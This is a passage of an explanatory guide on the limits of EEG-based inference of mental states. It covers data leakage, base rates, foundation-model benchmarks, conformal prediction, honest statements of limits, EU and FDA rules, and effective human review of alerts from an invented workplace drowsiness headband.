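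The 40% rate makes the evidence weak, because its strength depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 2 in this example. The invented headband does much better, flagging 90% of drowsy checks and 5% of the others, a ratio of 18. The starting probability still matters a great deal in both cases.

| Probability beforehand | After a pattern with rates of 80% and 40% | After a headband alert, with rates of 90% and 5% |
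|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 27% |
| 10% | 18% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |

Repeating the reading helps less than people expect. If the two readings' errors were independent, seeing the weaker pattern twice would raise the probability that the reading is correct from 50% to 80%. But a driver who is resting her eyes at a loading bay will produce much the same rhythms thirty seconds later, so the second reading will mostly repeat the first one's mistake.

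Chandler describes some ways to reduce the problem. Researchers can record brain activity in a wider range of mental states, or combine several kinds of measurement. They can also ask a narrower question. Machine learning has done well at identifying which of several kinds of object a person is looking at, when the experimenter already knows that the answer is on the list. In a workplace, nobody can be sure of that. If the developers trained the headband's model only on "drowsy" and "alert" recordings, it will label a driver as one or the other even if she is bored, praying or listening to the radio with her eyes shut.

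### People the developers never recorded

Developers rarely have enough volunteers, so they cut each recording into short segments and treat every segment as a separate example. Five minutes of EEG yields 150 two-second segments. If developers assign segments to the training and test sets at random, nearly every volunteer will have segments in both. A person's EEG has stable individual features, so a model can identify the person and repeat the label from her training segments. Because of this overlap, which researchers call data leakage, the model will score very well on the test even if it has learned nothing about the disease.

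Brookshire and colleagues measured the effect by rebuilding and testing two published neural networks. When they assigned segments to the training and test sets at random, the first network identified dementia due to Alzheimer's disease with 99.8% accuracy. When they kept all of each person's segments in the same set, accuracy fell to 53.0%, with a confidence interval of 43% to 65%. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The second network detected seizures in recordings from 14 patients, and its accuracy fell less. Each patient supplied both seizure and non-seizure segments, so recognising the patient did not reveal whether a segment contained a seizure.

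*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) reports the same collapse with a different type of model in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and adults with Parkinson's disease. Its figures are for balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Task | People | Segments assigned at random | Tested on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's dementia (Brookshire and colleagues) | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
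| Seizures (Brookshire and colleagues) | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| ADHD (Aggul) | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease (Aggul) | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |

Balanced accuracy matters in the last row because 100 of the 149 participants had Parkinson's. The model's ordinary accuracy on new people was 68%, but diagnosing everyone with the disease would have scored about 67%.

Leaky tests are common. Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 papers that used deep learning on EEG to identify neurological and psychiatric conditions, and only 17 clearly avoided leakage. Their search was not exhaustive, and they counted a paper as leaky if it described splitting recordings into segments but did not mention keeping each person's data in either the training set or the test set, so a few of those studies may be sound. A buyer whose brochure doesn't mention this separation can't rule out a leak either, and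 should treat the omission as a bad sign.

Some brain signals remain predictive in a fair test. Aggul's best network for ADHD reached 73% on new children, and *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* reports 72.7% for a compact network. Both studies used recordings of the same 121 children, so the second does not independently confirm the first. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* reports a much better result for depression, 93.5% balanced accuracy on people outside the training set. The result comes from a single dataset, and its depressed and healthy volunteers could differ in something other than depression. A second clinic should repeat the test before anyone screens patients this way.

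Training and testing a model on different people is necessary but not sufficient. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns that developers also leak information if they choose the most useful electrodes or features from the whole dataset before splitting it. They can also leak it by trying fifty versions of a model and reporting whichever did best on the test set. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) describes a remedy called a nested split. Developers train the model on data from one group of people, use a second group to choose between versions, and report the result from a third group whose data they have not used before.

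Sample size should be counted in people. Aggul had 15,014 segments from the ADHD study, but they came from only 121 children, so the confidence interval for his best network still ran from 66% to 80%. A provider that advertises "two million brain readings" should therefore state how many people they came from.

### What EEG foundation models have changed

A foundation model might solve the shortage of volunteers, because most of the pooled recordings it learns from need no labels. If the model has learned general features of brain activity, it should need little adaptation to a new task and should work on people whose recordings were not in its training data. Several benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 tested this.

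*AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) found that foundation models showed promise in transferring to new people, but not on every dataset. On Sleep-EDF, a public collection of sleep recordings, the best foundation model scored 69.47% and the best conventional model 69.55%. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 foundation models with specialist models across 13 datasets, including fatigue detection data. It tested each model on a person it had not seen, and separately with a small amount of that person's data. Specialist models without pretraining remained competitive on many tasks, and larger foundation models were not reliably better.

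More recent results favour foundation models. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) compared 30 foundation models with 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks, in more than 20,000 evaluations, and the foundation models did better on most tasks. Extra parameters did not consistently improve performance, but more pretraining data did. Pretraining also helped more when developers supplied more labelled examples for the task itself, so a depot with almost no labelled recordings should expect the least benefit.

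A foundation model's performance still depends heavily on how it is adapted to the task. Linear probing tests how general a model's features are by freezing the model and training only a small final layer. Liu and colleagues found that training only this layer was often insufficient. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), seven foundation models outranked a specialist network called EEGConformer when researchers retrained each whole model, but only five did under linear probing. A provider therefore cannot use a well-known foundation model as is and rely on its published scores, since most of the performance may depend on retraining for the task.

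These rankings can help a developer choose which model to start from. They don't establish that any model is accurate enough to act on, because a model can rank first on a task and still be wrong a third of the time. Pretraining also adds a new way for test data to leak into training, because the pooled recordings may already contain the test set. Chen and colleagues excluded results with this overlap from their overall comparisons, and buyers should ask whether their provider did the same.

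### From the group to the individual

Average accuracy across many new people may not describe any of them well. The guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with simulated EEG from 30 people. Accuracy on new people was 71% overall, but ranged from 50% to 95% for individuals. If the depot tells a driver that the headband is "71% accurate", she still doesn't know how accurate it is for her.

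The problem is worse when the association is weak. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used scans of around 50,000 people to examine how differences in brain structure and connectivity relate to differences in cognitive ability and mental health. In its main analysis the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that held up in a second sample was 0.16. The typical brain-imaging study at the time had about 25 participants. With so few people, chance alone could shift a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, which explains how small studies kept finding large effects that nobody could reproduce.

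A correlation of 0.16 is nearly useless for judging a person, even when it is real, replicable and scientifically interesting. If both measures follow bell curves, a brain measure with that correlation identifies the higher scorer of two people picked at random about 55% of the time.

The paper set off a dispute about sample sizes. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied that models combining many brain features do better than single features, and that 75 to 500 people were enough for five of the six characteristics they tried. The original team answered in *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023). They ran the same method on a larger and more diverse set of children, for 64 combinations of a brain measure and a characteristic, and found that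 31% of the results replicated with 1,000 people and none with 75. They also described a competition on autism imaging in which researchers' internal test scores improved the longer they worked on the data, but the models with the best internal scores did worse on data the organisers had held back.

Later work turned from sample size to study design. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, showed that researchers can strengthen an association by scanning the same people more than once or by recruiting more people from the extremes. Both are legitimate ways to discover an effect, but recruiting from the extremes is a poor way to predict performance at a depot, because drivers are rarely either perfectly rested or awake for thirty hours, and the cases in between are the hard ones. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet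 (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, examined the methods for estimating replicability, so the exact sample sizes needed remain open to argument.

These studies mostly concern lasting differences between people, and none of them tested a drowsiness headband. Both sides of the dispute accept that changes within one person are easier to detect. Spisak and colleagues point to a brain-imaging measure of pain that researchers developed with only 20 participants and that later showed large effects in more than 600 people from 20 other studies. A claim that someone is drowsier than she was an hour ago is therefore more promising than a claim that she is an anxious person or generally concentrates poorly. Recruiters want claims about lasting traits, which have the weakest support.

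### Calibration and cooperation

One answer to the group-to-individual problem is to fit the model to each person. For seizures, Brookshire and colleagues note that this would require a large set of labelled recordings from every patient, which limits its clinical use. A depot would need recordings of each driver both alert and drowsy, and getting the drowsy recordings would mean keeping her up all night. It could instead record only her normal, alert state and look for departures from it, but the headband would then detect a change without showing whether drowsiness caused it.

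Decoding also depends on what the person does. Horiuchi draws on work by Han and Chen, who argue that task design, calibration, cooperation and resistance help determine whether a brain is "readable". The UK data protection regulator (ICO, 2023) separates active devices, which need the wearer to perform a deliberate mental task, from passive ones, which record states such as fatigue without prompting or effort. An active device produces nothing useful if the wearer doesn't try, and the wearer can still spoil a passive device's signal, deliberately or by chewing gum.

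An implant's success with a willing patient is almost no evidence that a headband will work on a reluctant employee. According to the ICO, implants give the most accurate and detailed information, though scarring may reduce their effectiveness over time, while the output of wearables is often a simple either/or category. A paralysed patient who uses an implant to move a cursor wants the decoder to work, will repeat the training exercises, and sees at once when the cursor goes the wrong way. A driver puts on a headband in a slightly different position each morning, has no reason to help it work, and gets no feedback that would let anyone correct it.

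A failed recording should therefore count as missing data. If the depot treats an unusable signal as a sign of drowsiness or an uncooperative attitude, it draws an inference the equipment does not support.

### Other days, other devices and drift

*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* explains that EEG segments recorded close together in time share slow electrical drifts, the same electrode contact and the same background brain state. A model trained and tested within one session can rely on all three. The fair test for a system that will follow the same person over months is to train it on some days and test it on others.

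Longer recordings help make brain measurements repeatable. On a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, Marek and colleagues report a reliability of 0.79 for brain connectivity in a study with 60 minutes of scanning per person, but only 0.39 in one with six minutes. These figures come from fMRI, and the studies differed in other ways, but anyone who judges a person on thirty seconds of EEG should at least check how often the next thirty seconds give the same result.

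A model that is accurate with one headset can be inaccurate with another because headsets differ in the number and position of their electrodes. Chen and colleagues found that models built to accept varying electrode layouts outperformed fixed ones in most of the configurations they tried. The provider still has to show results for the headset it sells, because accuracy with a hospital cap does not carry over to a band with four dry electrodes.

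After deployment, performance can worsen without any visible fault because of changes that engineers call drift. Electrodes may wear out, the provider may update the software that cleans the signal, the depot may take on older drivers, or a new rota may move half the staff to nights. Moving staff to nights changes how common drowsiness is, which alters the share of alerts that are correct even if the headband performs exactly as before.

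A simple way for a depot to watch for drift is to plot three numbers each month: the share of checks that produce an alert, the share in which the headband abstains, and the share of alerts that a supervisor confirms. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to investigate. None of them measures missed cases, so the depot also needs to check a random sample of drivers the headband did not flag, with an independent measure such as a short reaction test.

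A proper retest compares the headband with that independent measure, and it makes sense:

- before the depot first relies on the alerts
- after any change to the headset, the software, the model or the threshold
- when the depot extends the headband to new kinds of staff, shifts or decisions
- when the monthly numbers move, or one worker's alerts keep proving false
- at a fixed interval, such as once a year, even if nothing seems to have changed

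The retest has to be large enough to reveal a problem. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 checks will include about 20 in which the driver is drowsy. If the headband detects 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Repeated checks on the same few drivers make the result even less certain.

### The groups who will wear it

An overall figure can hide a group for whom the system works badly. In the depot example, 980 checks on wakeful drivers produced 49 false alerts. If a tenth of those checks came from drivers for whom specificity is only 77%, and specificity for everyone else is 97%, overall specificity would still be the advertised 95%. But about 23 of the 49 false alerts, nearly half, would fall on those drivers.

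Several ordinary causes could produce such a group:

- **Medication.** Benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, add fast activity to the EEG, while some epilepsy and psychiatric drugs slow its rhythms. Depending on the drug, a headband might miss real drowsiness or report it in someone who is alert.
- **Sleep.** Weeks of short nights alter the waking EEG, as do sleep disorders. Shift workers will therefore differ from the students who typically volunteer for experiments.
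- **Movement.** Chewing, talking and turning the head all disturb the signal, so a driver who loads her own lorry will have worse recordings than one who stays in the cab.
- **Electrode contact.** Thick or tightly coiled hair, braids and locs can hold electrodes away from the scalp, and a weak contact makes the signal noisier. This affects Black workers disproportionately.

If a provider removes bad recordings from a validation study and reports accuracy on the rest, these problems remain, and its figures describe only the people whom the headband suits. The provider should report how often the device gives no reading in each group, since a driver who gets no reading on most shifts has no protection from it on those shifts.

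The model may also perform poorly on groups it wasn't trained on. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues cite work in which brain-imaging models trained on white Americans performed poorly on African Americans, and vice versa. That finding concerns MRI and differences between people, so it doesn't prove that a drowsiness detector has the same fault, but providers should test for it. The ICO warns that inaccurate neurodata creates a significant risk of discrimination in workplaces, and that even accurate data could lead to unfair decisions.

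Testing only a few people from a subgroup gives little assurance that the headband works for that subgroup. If the provider tested ten people with braided hair and the headband worked for all ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in four. A finding of no difference between groups is therefore informative only if the provider also reports how many people were in each group.

### Whether the brain data add anything

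Even without electrodes, the depot has the rota, the time of day and the hours since each driver's last break. A camera can time a driver's eyelid closures, and the lorry can log the steering. A headband that passes every earlier test might still be detecting only the time of day, which the depot already has.

Researchers can test whether EEG adds anything to the simple measures by comparing three models on the same drivers: one that uses the simple measures, one that uses EEG, and one that uses both. EEG is worth including only if the combined model clearly beats the simple one on people neither model was trained on. The foundation-model benchmarks can't show this because they compare one EEG model with another. For the dementia recordings, the equivalent test would be whether an EEG model could beat a guess based on the patient's age.

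This test is especially important for brain data because collecting them is intrusive. If the rota and a reaction test work as well, the employer has no good reason to record anyone's brain activity. The case for collecting brain data is stronger for a patient who cannot speak or move, because simpler measures may not exist.

Asking the person is also a simple way to measure their mental state. Chandler asks whether it is fair to treat an inference from brain data as more authoritative than someone's own report. A drowsy driver's report may be wrong, but a provider that claims its headband is more reliable should have compared its readings with drivers' own reports.

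### When a modest signal is enough

Supporters of these systems argue that a weak signal can still be useful, and they are right about some uses. Suppose the depot considers one missed drowsy driver as bad as 20 needless phone calls. A call is then worthwhile whenever the probability of drowsiness exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. After a headband alert on an ordinary shift, the probability is 27%, well above that threshold, so phoning the driver is justified even though most alerts are false.

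A modest signal is useful when it moves the probability across the point at which someone would act differently. The weaker pattern from the earlier example, with rates of 80% and 40%, raises the probability that a driver is drowsy from 2% to only 4%. The supervisor should not phone at either probability, so the pattern is useless to her. On a night shift where 3% of checks find a drowsy driver, the same pattern raises the probability to 6%, which is high enough that she should phone.

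That argument holds only if the signal also exists in new people. The Alzheimer's network that scored 53% did not show even a modest signal, because its result was indistinguishable from guessing.

It also applies to one action at a time. If the depot thinks that punishing an innocent driver is 20 times worse than failing to punish a guilty one, it needs a probability above 95% before it disciplines anyone. The alert that justified the phone call gives a probability of only 27%, which is too low to justify discipline.

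## Writing an honest statement of limits

An alert with a 27% chance of being right justifies a phone call but not discipline. A supervisor can make that distinction only if she sees the figure. A statement of limits shows it to everyone who relies on an alert or is affected by one. The provider and the depot have to write the statement together, because the provider knows how it tested the headband and only the depot can find out how often its own drivers are drowsy.

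### What the statement must contain

1. The exact claim, including the period it covers and how the provider defined the state
2. What the system does not infer
3. The people the provider tested it on
4. Its error rates at the threshold in use
5. The share of alerts that are right at the local frequency of the condition
6. Known causes of error, such as medication or a loose electrode
7. When the system abstains, and how often
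8. The date of the last test, with the headset model and software version

The second item should name the conclusions readers are most likely to draw anyway. For the headband, these are inattention, carelessness, illness and unfitness to drive.

The third item needs the number of people, because samples in this field can be very small. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of closed-loop medical devices that use AI or similarly complex algorithms. Of those studies, 53 reported samples of fewer than five people.

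Error rates belong to a threshold, so a depot that changes the threshold needs new figures from the provider.

Providers are least often able to supply the fifth item, because it depends on the depot's own drivers. A depot that doesn't yet know how often its drivers are drowsy should print a range. For the headband, 15% of alerts are right if the driver is drowsy in 1% of checks, 27% if in 2%, and 49% if in 5%.

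### How wording changes the claim

Suppose the supervisor's screen could show either "EEG pattern often seen in drowsiness" or "Worker was inattentive". The second is a much stronger claim. It presents a resemblance between recordings as a fact about the driver. It also replaces drowsiness, which the provider tested, with inattention, which it did not test. The two are different, since a rested driver can be looking at her phone and a tired one can be concentrating hard. "Inattentive" also implies fault, so it will look like evidence of misconduct when someone opens the personnel file a year later.

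Even the first line can mislead, because many readers will take it to mean that most drivers with the pattern are drowsy. A better alert would read: "EEG pattern often seen in drowsiness. About 1 in 4 alerts here is right. Phone the driver to check."

### A sample notice

The depot could give each driver this notice before her first shift with the headband. The test details are invented, like the headband itself.

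> **Your drowsiness headband.** An alert means that 30 seconds of your brain signal looked like recordings from volunteers who were sleepy and reacting slowly. It does not show that you were inattentive, careless, ill or unfit to drive. Most alerts are wrong. In 1,000 typical checks at this depot, the headband gives about 67 alerts, about 18 for drowsy drivers and 49 for drivers who are not drowsy. It also misses about 2 in every 20 drowsy checks, so you should stop if you feel tired, even without an alert. The maker tested the headband on 212 people aged 21 to 58. Only nine of them worked nights and none took epilepsy medicine, so we do not know how well it works for people who do either. Resting your eyes, chewing, a loose band and some medicines can cause a false alert. If the signal is poor or unclear, the screen shows "no reading", which we do not count against you. After an alert, your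 supervisor will phone you and may ask you to take a break. We do not use alerts for pay, appraisals or discipline. If you think an alert was wrong, you can tell your supervisor or your union representative. The headband was last tested here on 14 September 2026, with headset B and software 3.2.

The notice includes a promise about pay, appraisals and discipline. If the depot breaks that promise, the notice becomes false even though all its figures are still correct. The notice leaves out neural networks and the number of brain readings in the training data, because neither would help a driver decide anything.

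### What different readers need

A regulator would need more detail than the driver's notice gives, and a regulator's file would be useless to a supervisor while a lorry is on the motorway.

| Reader | Decision | What they need | Where they should find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Whether to buy the system, and for which uses | Results by group and threshold, compatible headsets, conditions under which the results no longer hold | Instructions for use, before purchase |
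| Reviewer | What to do about this alert | Share of local alerts that are right, quality of this recording, likely causes of a false alert | The alert screen |
| Affected person | Whether to wear the device or question a result | The claim, how often it is wrong, what happens after an alert | One page before first use, and again when an alert has consequences |
| Regulator | Whether the evidence supports the provider's claims | Test plan, labels, raw counts, discarded recordings, later changes | The technical file |

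*Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for clinical devices. A regulator may need documentation that traces how the model works, a clinician may need a graph with a confidence interval, and a patient may need a short rationale to support informed consent.

All four versions should be based on the same tests, and a buyer who reads "95% accurate" in a brochure should also read that most alerts are wrong.

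### When the system should give no answer

The headband may return no result either because the signal is too poor to use or because it is clean but ambiguous. The statement should count these cases separately, since a poor signal calls for refitting the band, while an ambiguous one is a reason to try another test. For poor signals, Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues recommend that software automatically exclude the faulty data and log the exclusion.

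Abstention can also make error rates look better than they are, so an honest statement gives the figures both with and without abstentions. Suppose the depot's checks include 20 on drowsy drivers, and the headband abstains on four and flags 14 of the other 16. The provider can report a sensitivity of 88% by leaving out the abstentions, but only 14 of the 20 checks, or 70%, produced an alert.

For ambiguous signals, engineers need a rule for how much uncertainty is too much. Conformal prediction, a method that the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, provides one. Instead of a single label, the system gives a set of labels, and the method guarantees that the set will contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For the headband it works as follows:

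1. The provider sets aside labelled checks that it did not use for training, say one from each of 99 drivers.
2. For each check, it subtracts the model's score for the correct label from 1. If a driver was drowsy and the model scored "drowsy" at 0.83, the result is 0.17. A large result means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.60.
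4. For a new check, the software keeps every label whose result would be no larger than 0.60, which means every label with a score of at least 0.40.

If the model scores "drowsy" at 0.83, "awake" gets 0.17, so the set contains only "drowsy" and the headband raises an alert. If it scores "drowsy" at 0.55, "awake" gets 0.45. Both labels stay in the set, and the headband shows "no reading".

In general, with *n* labelled checks and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the result at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

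The guarantee comes from counting. If the new driver is drawn from the same population as the 99, her result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the cut-off will be high and many sets will contain both labels.

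However, the 90% is an average over all checks. At this depot, a headband that always gave "awake" as its result would be right in more than 90% of checks while missing every drowsy driver. Coverage can also differ between drivers. If the sets contain the correct label in 95% of checks for most drivers, but only 45% for drivers who account for a tenth of the checks, the average is still 90%. The provider can set separate cut-offs for drowsy and awake checks, or for each group of drivers, so that the guarantee holds within each. This requires enough labelled checks in each category or group, and drowsy checks are the hardest to collect.

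Definite answers can be right less than 90% of the time, because the guarantee also counts sets with both labels, which cannot be wrong. If half of 1,000 checks produce such sets, all 100 permitted errors can fall on the 500 definite answers, making 20% of them wrong. Printing "90% guaranteed" next to the word "drowsy" would therefore be misleading.

The counting argument also fails if new drivers differ from the original 99. Suppose the depot issues the headband to night staff, and the correct label now scores below 0.40 in a quarter of checks. Coverage falls to 75%, but the software keeps producing sets as if coverage were still 90%. Coverage can also fall when the proportion of drowsy checks changes. If the sets contain the correct label for 91% of awake checks and 50% of drowsy ones, average coverage is about 90% when 2% of checks are drowsy, but 87% when 10% are. The depot can discover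 either problem only by labelling fresh checks, so a statement that claims coverage should specify when the provider last calibrated the system, and on whom.

### What clinicians want explained

A statement of limits describes a system's general performance, but many developers also try to explain individual outputs. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on what users of neurotechnology want from such explanations. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the researchers interviewed 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland, all of whom worked with closed-loop devices.

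The clinicians were most concerned about whether the output was safe, helped patients and made clinical sense. Eleven of the 20 raised these concerns. Seven stressed clear safety limits, for example to prevent a device from doing something dangerous while the patient was driving. Nine thought charts and summary statistics would help them understand the training data, which they wanted to compare with their own patients. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in a network. Only three asked, unprompted, for formal explanation methods such as rankings of the most influential inputs.

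Those rankings are an example of feature attribution, the most common way of explaining a model's output. One popular version, SHAP, takes the difference between a model's score for a particular case and its average score, and divides that difference among the inputs. Suppose the headband's average score is 0.10 and a driver gets 0.83. SHAP might attribute 0.50 of the 0.73 difference to slow brain rhythms, 0.18 to a loss of fast ones and 0.05 to eye movement.

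These numbers describe the model's arithmetic, but the supervisor wants to know whether the driver is drowsy, and slow rhythms could also come from medication. The display also omits the false-alarm rate and whether the provider tested anyone like this driver. One interviewee described a model that relied on a hormone level, which turned out to be a proxy for a medicine that only very sick patients received. An attribution display could correctly show that the model relied on the hormone without showing why.

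The same story also shows how attribution can be useful, because a clinician who knew the medicine could recognise the result as nonsense. This is harder with brain signals. Schopp, Starke and Ienca point out that doctors know what a blood pressure reading means but are not typically trained to interpret raw electrical waveforms. This is less of a problem for neurologists who read EEGs every day, but a depot supervisor certainly lacks the training.

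The study's twenty German-speaking specialists, only two of them women, cannot represent clinicians in general. Interviews also record what people say they want, which may not be what improves their decisions. Few clinicians have had much chance to try such displays, because only 14 of the 161 studies in the 2026 review used any explanation method. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues have since outlined NeuroXplain, a reference design for brain-stimulation devices. It includes a dashboard that shows clinicians the signal, the patient's symptoms and whether existing evidence supports the AI's recommendation. They illustrate the dashboard with dummy data and argue that clinical studies should measure whether explanations improve decisions.

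### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must cover:

- the system's intended purpose and its level of accuracy, including the metrics used
- known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks
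- performance for specific groups and specifications for the input data, "when appropriate"
- information that helps deployers interpret the output, "where applicable"
- human oversight measures, maintenance needs and any changes the provider planned in advance

This covers most of the eight items, but the qualifying phrases leave providers considerable discretion over the results for each group. The article doesn't expressly require a list of what the system cannot infer, an abstention rate or the date of the last test. It also doesn't require predictive value at the local frequency, so a depot that wants the 27% has to calculate it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, none of these requirements applies before December 2027.

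According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, keep its logs, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A separate paragraph requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. That paragraph does not cover a patient whose seizure detector is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

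Article 50 requires deployers to tell people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* confirm that the article's duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The duty to inform does not cover the headband's drowsiness alerts, because fatigue is not an emotion, but it would cover panic detection.

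Under the notice duties in Articles 26 and 50, the depot must tell drivers that a system is in use, but it does not have to tell them how often the system is wrong. The GDPR's transparency rules and the separate right to an explanation of certain decisions may entitle drivers to more information, but a depot that wants its drivers to understand an alert will have to tell them more than the AI Act's notice duties require.

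In the United States, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI-enabled medical devices would cover the headband only if it counted as a medical device. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an FDA draft, recommends that labelling explain what the output means, how far the device automates the task, and what happens if it loses an input. The labelling should also describe the data behind the model, including its sources, sample size, demographics and the standard used to decide the correct answer, and should suit the intended user's reading level. The draft separately recommends that manufacturers tell the FDA which alert thresholds users can change and how the device performs at the preset options.

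None of this is binding, although regulations already require adequate directions for use. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027. A final guidance from August 2025 covers changes that manufacturers plan in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that such plans can let a manufacturer alter an approved device without a new submission and include labelling or notification requirements. A hospital should therefore check that its error rates are for the software version it is running.

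### Do people read it, and does it help?

Critics of disclosure say that people ignore it, and the UK citizens' jury on neurodata gives them some support. Nesta's *A citizens' jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* (dated to 22 July in Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar*, 2026) describes three online sessions in which 20 jurors watched videos, questioned specialists and voted. Many admitted that they don't read terms and conditions. They wanted short explanations and a chance to opt in to each use of their data.

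The jurors also doubted that information from companies would be enough. In one exercise, 19 of them each divided ten points among six safeguards. The three that regulators or lawmakers could impose, such as restrictions on certain uses, received more points than the three that companies could adopt. Some jurors preferred built-in privacy to opt-in controls because it depends less on what the user knows. On trustworthy neurotechnology, 13 of 20 chose freedom of choice as a priority and 12 chose control, but a notice provides neither to a driver who has to wear the headband to keep her job.

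An experiment suggests the jurors were being honest about their habits. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses letting the site share their data with employers and take their first-born child as payment. A depot that puts its error rates on page nine of a policy should assume most people won't see them.

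Some providers fear that people who read about the errors will stop trusting the product. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. The notice's "18 of 67" is therefore a better choice than "alerts may sometimes be inaccurate", and it is also more useful.

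Disclosure can also raise trust without justification. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What large language models know and what people think they know*, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a chatbot's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Explanations worded to match the model's confidence brought people's trust closer to its actual accuracy. A long statement of limits could therefore lead people to put too much trust in a headband that reads brain data poorly. Some evidence supports showing sets of possible answers instead. In a randomised trial (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people did better with conformal sets, which grow when the model is uncertain, than with fixed-size sets that were equally likely to contain the right answer.

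Standard disclaimers deserve more suspicion than figures do. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes an output shown to patients any less directive. The same doubt applies to a screen that shows "Driver 14: drowsy" in red above small print reading "for information only". The disclaimer may protect the provider in court, but it gives the supervisor no reason to doubt that particular alert.

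None of these experiments involved brain data or workers who could lose their jobs, so a depot should test its own notice. It can ask a dozen drivers and supervisors to read the notice and then say how many out of 100 alerts come from drowsy drivers. If most say about 90, the depot needs to rewrite the notice before anyone relies on it.

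## Setting up human review that can change the outcome

In the sample notice, the depot promises drivers that a supervisor will phone after each alert. That call is the depot's human review, and it protects a driver only if its result can depend on whether the driver is tired.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce a system's risks. Causal power is the ability to change the output or its effects, which a reviewer lacks if the stop button is broken or managers routinely ignore objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and how to avert it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

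Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, and that effective oversight is this responsibility plus the right intentions. A depot therefore cannot fairly blame a supervisor for a bad outcome if it gave him only a screen. They deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the setting. Knowledge is the hardest condition to meet with brain data.

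### Why rereading the score adds nothing

A supervisor who doubts an automated "drowsy" label cannot check the driver's state the way a loan officer who doubts an automated refusal can check the applicant's income. The score of 0.83 is no independent check, because the label was derived from it. The raw signal is slightly more useful because it may show that the sensor band had slipped, but if the recording is clean, rereading it only repeats the reasoning behind the alert. People are also more likely to defer to the system in this situation, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to an AI output the harder it is to verify independently.

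Having a specialist read the same EEG is also an unreliable check. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* describes substantial disagreement among experts looking for prolonged seizure activity in EEGs recorded with a reduced set of electrodes. A single reviewer usually interprets such recordings, so the result depends partly on who is on duty.

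The reviewer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the headband. Suppose the supervisor asks each flagged driver to pull over and take a short reaction test on her phone. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, and its errors are independent of the headband's. The supervisor stands a driver down, meaning that he orders a break, only if she fails. The 67 alerts from the earlier 1,000 checks then divide like this:

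| | Drowsy | Not drowsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the test and stands down | 14.4 | 7.4 | 21.8 |
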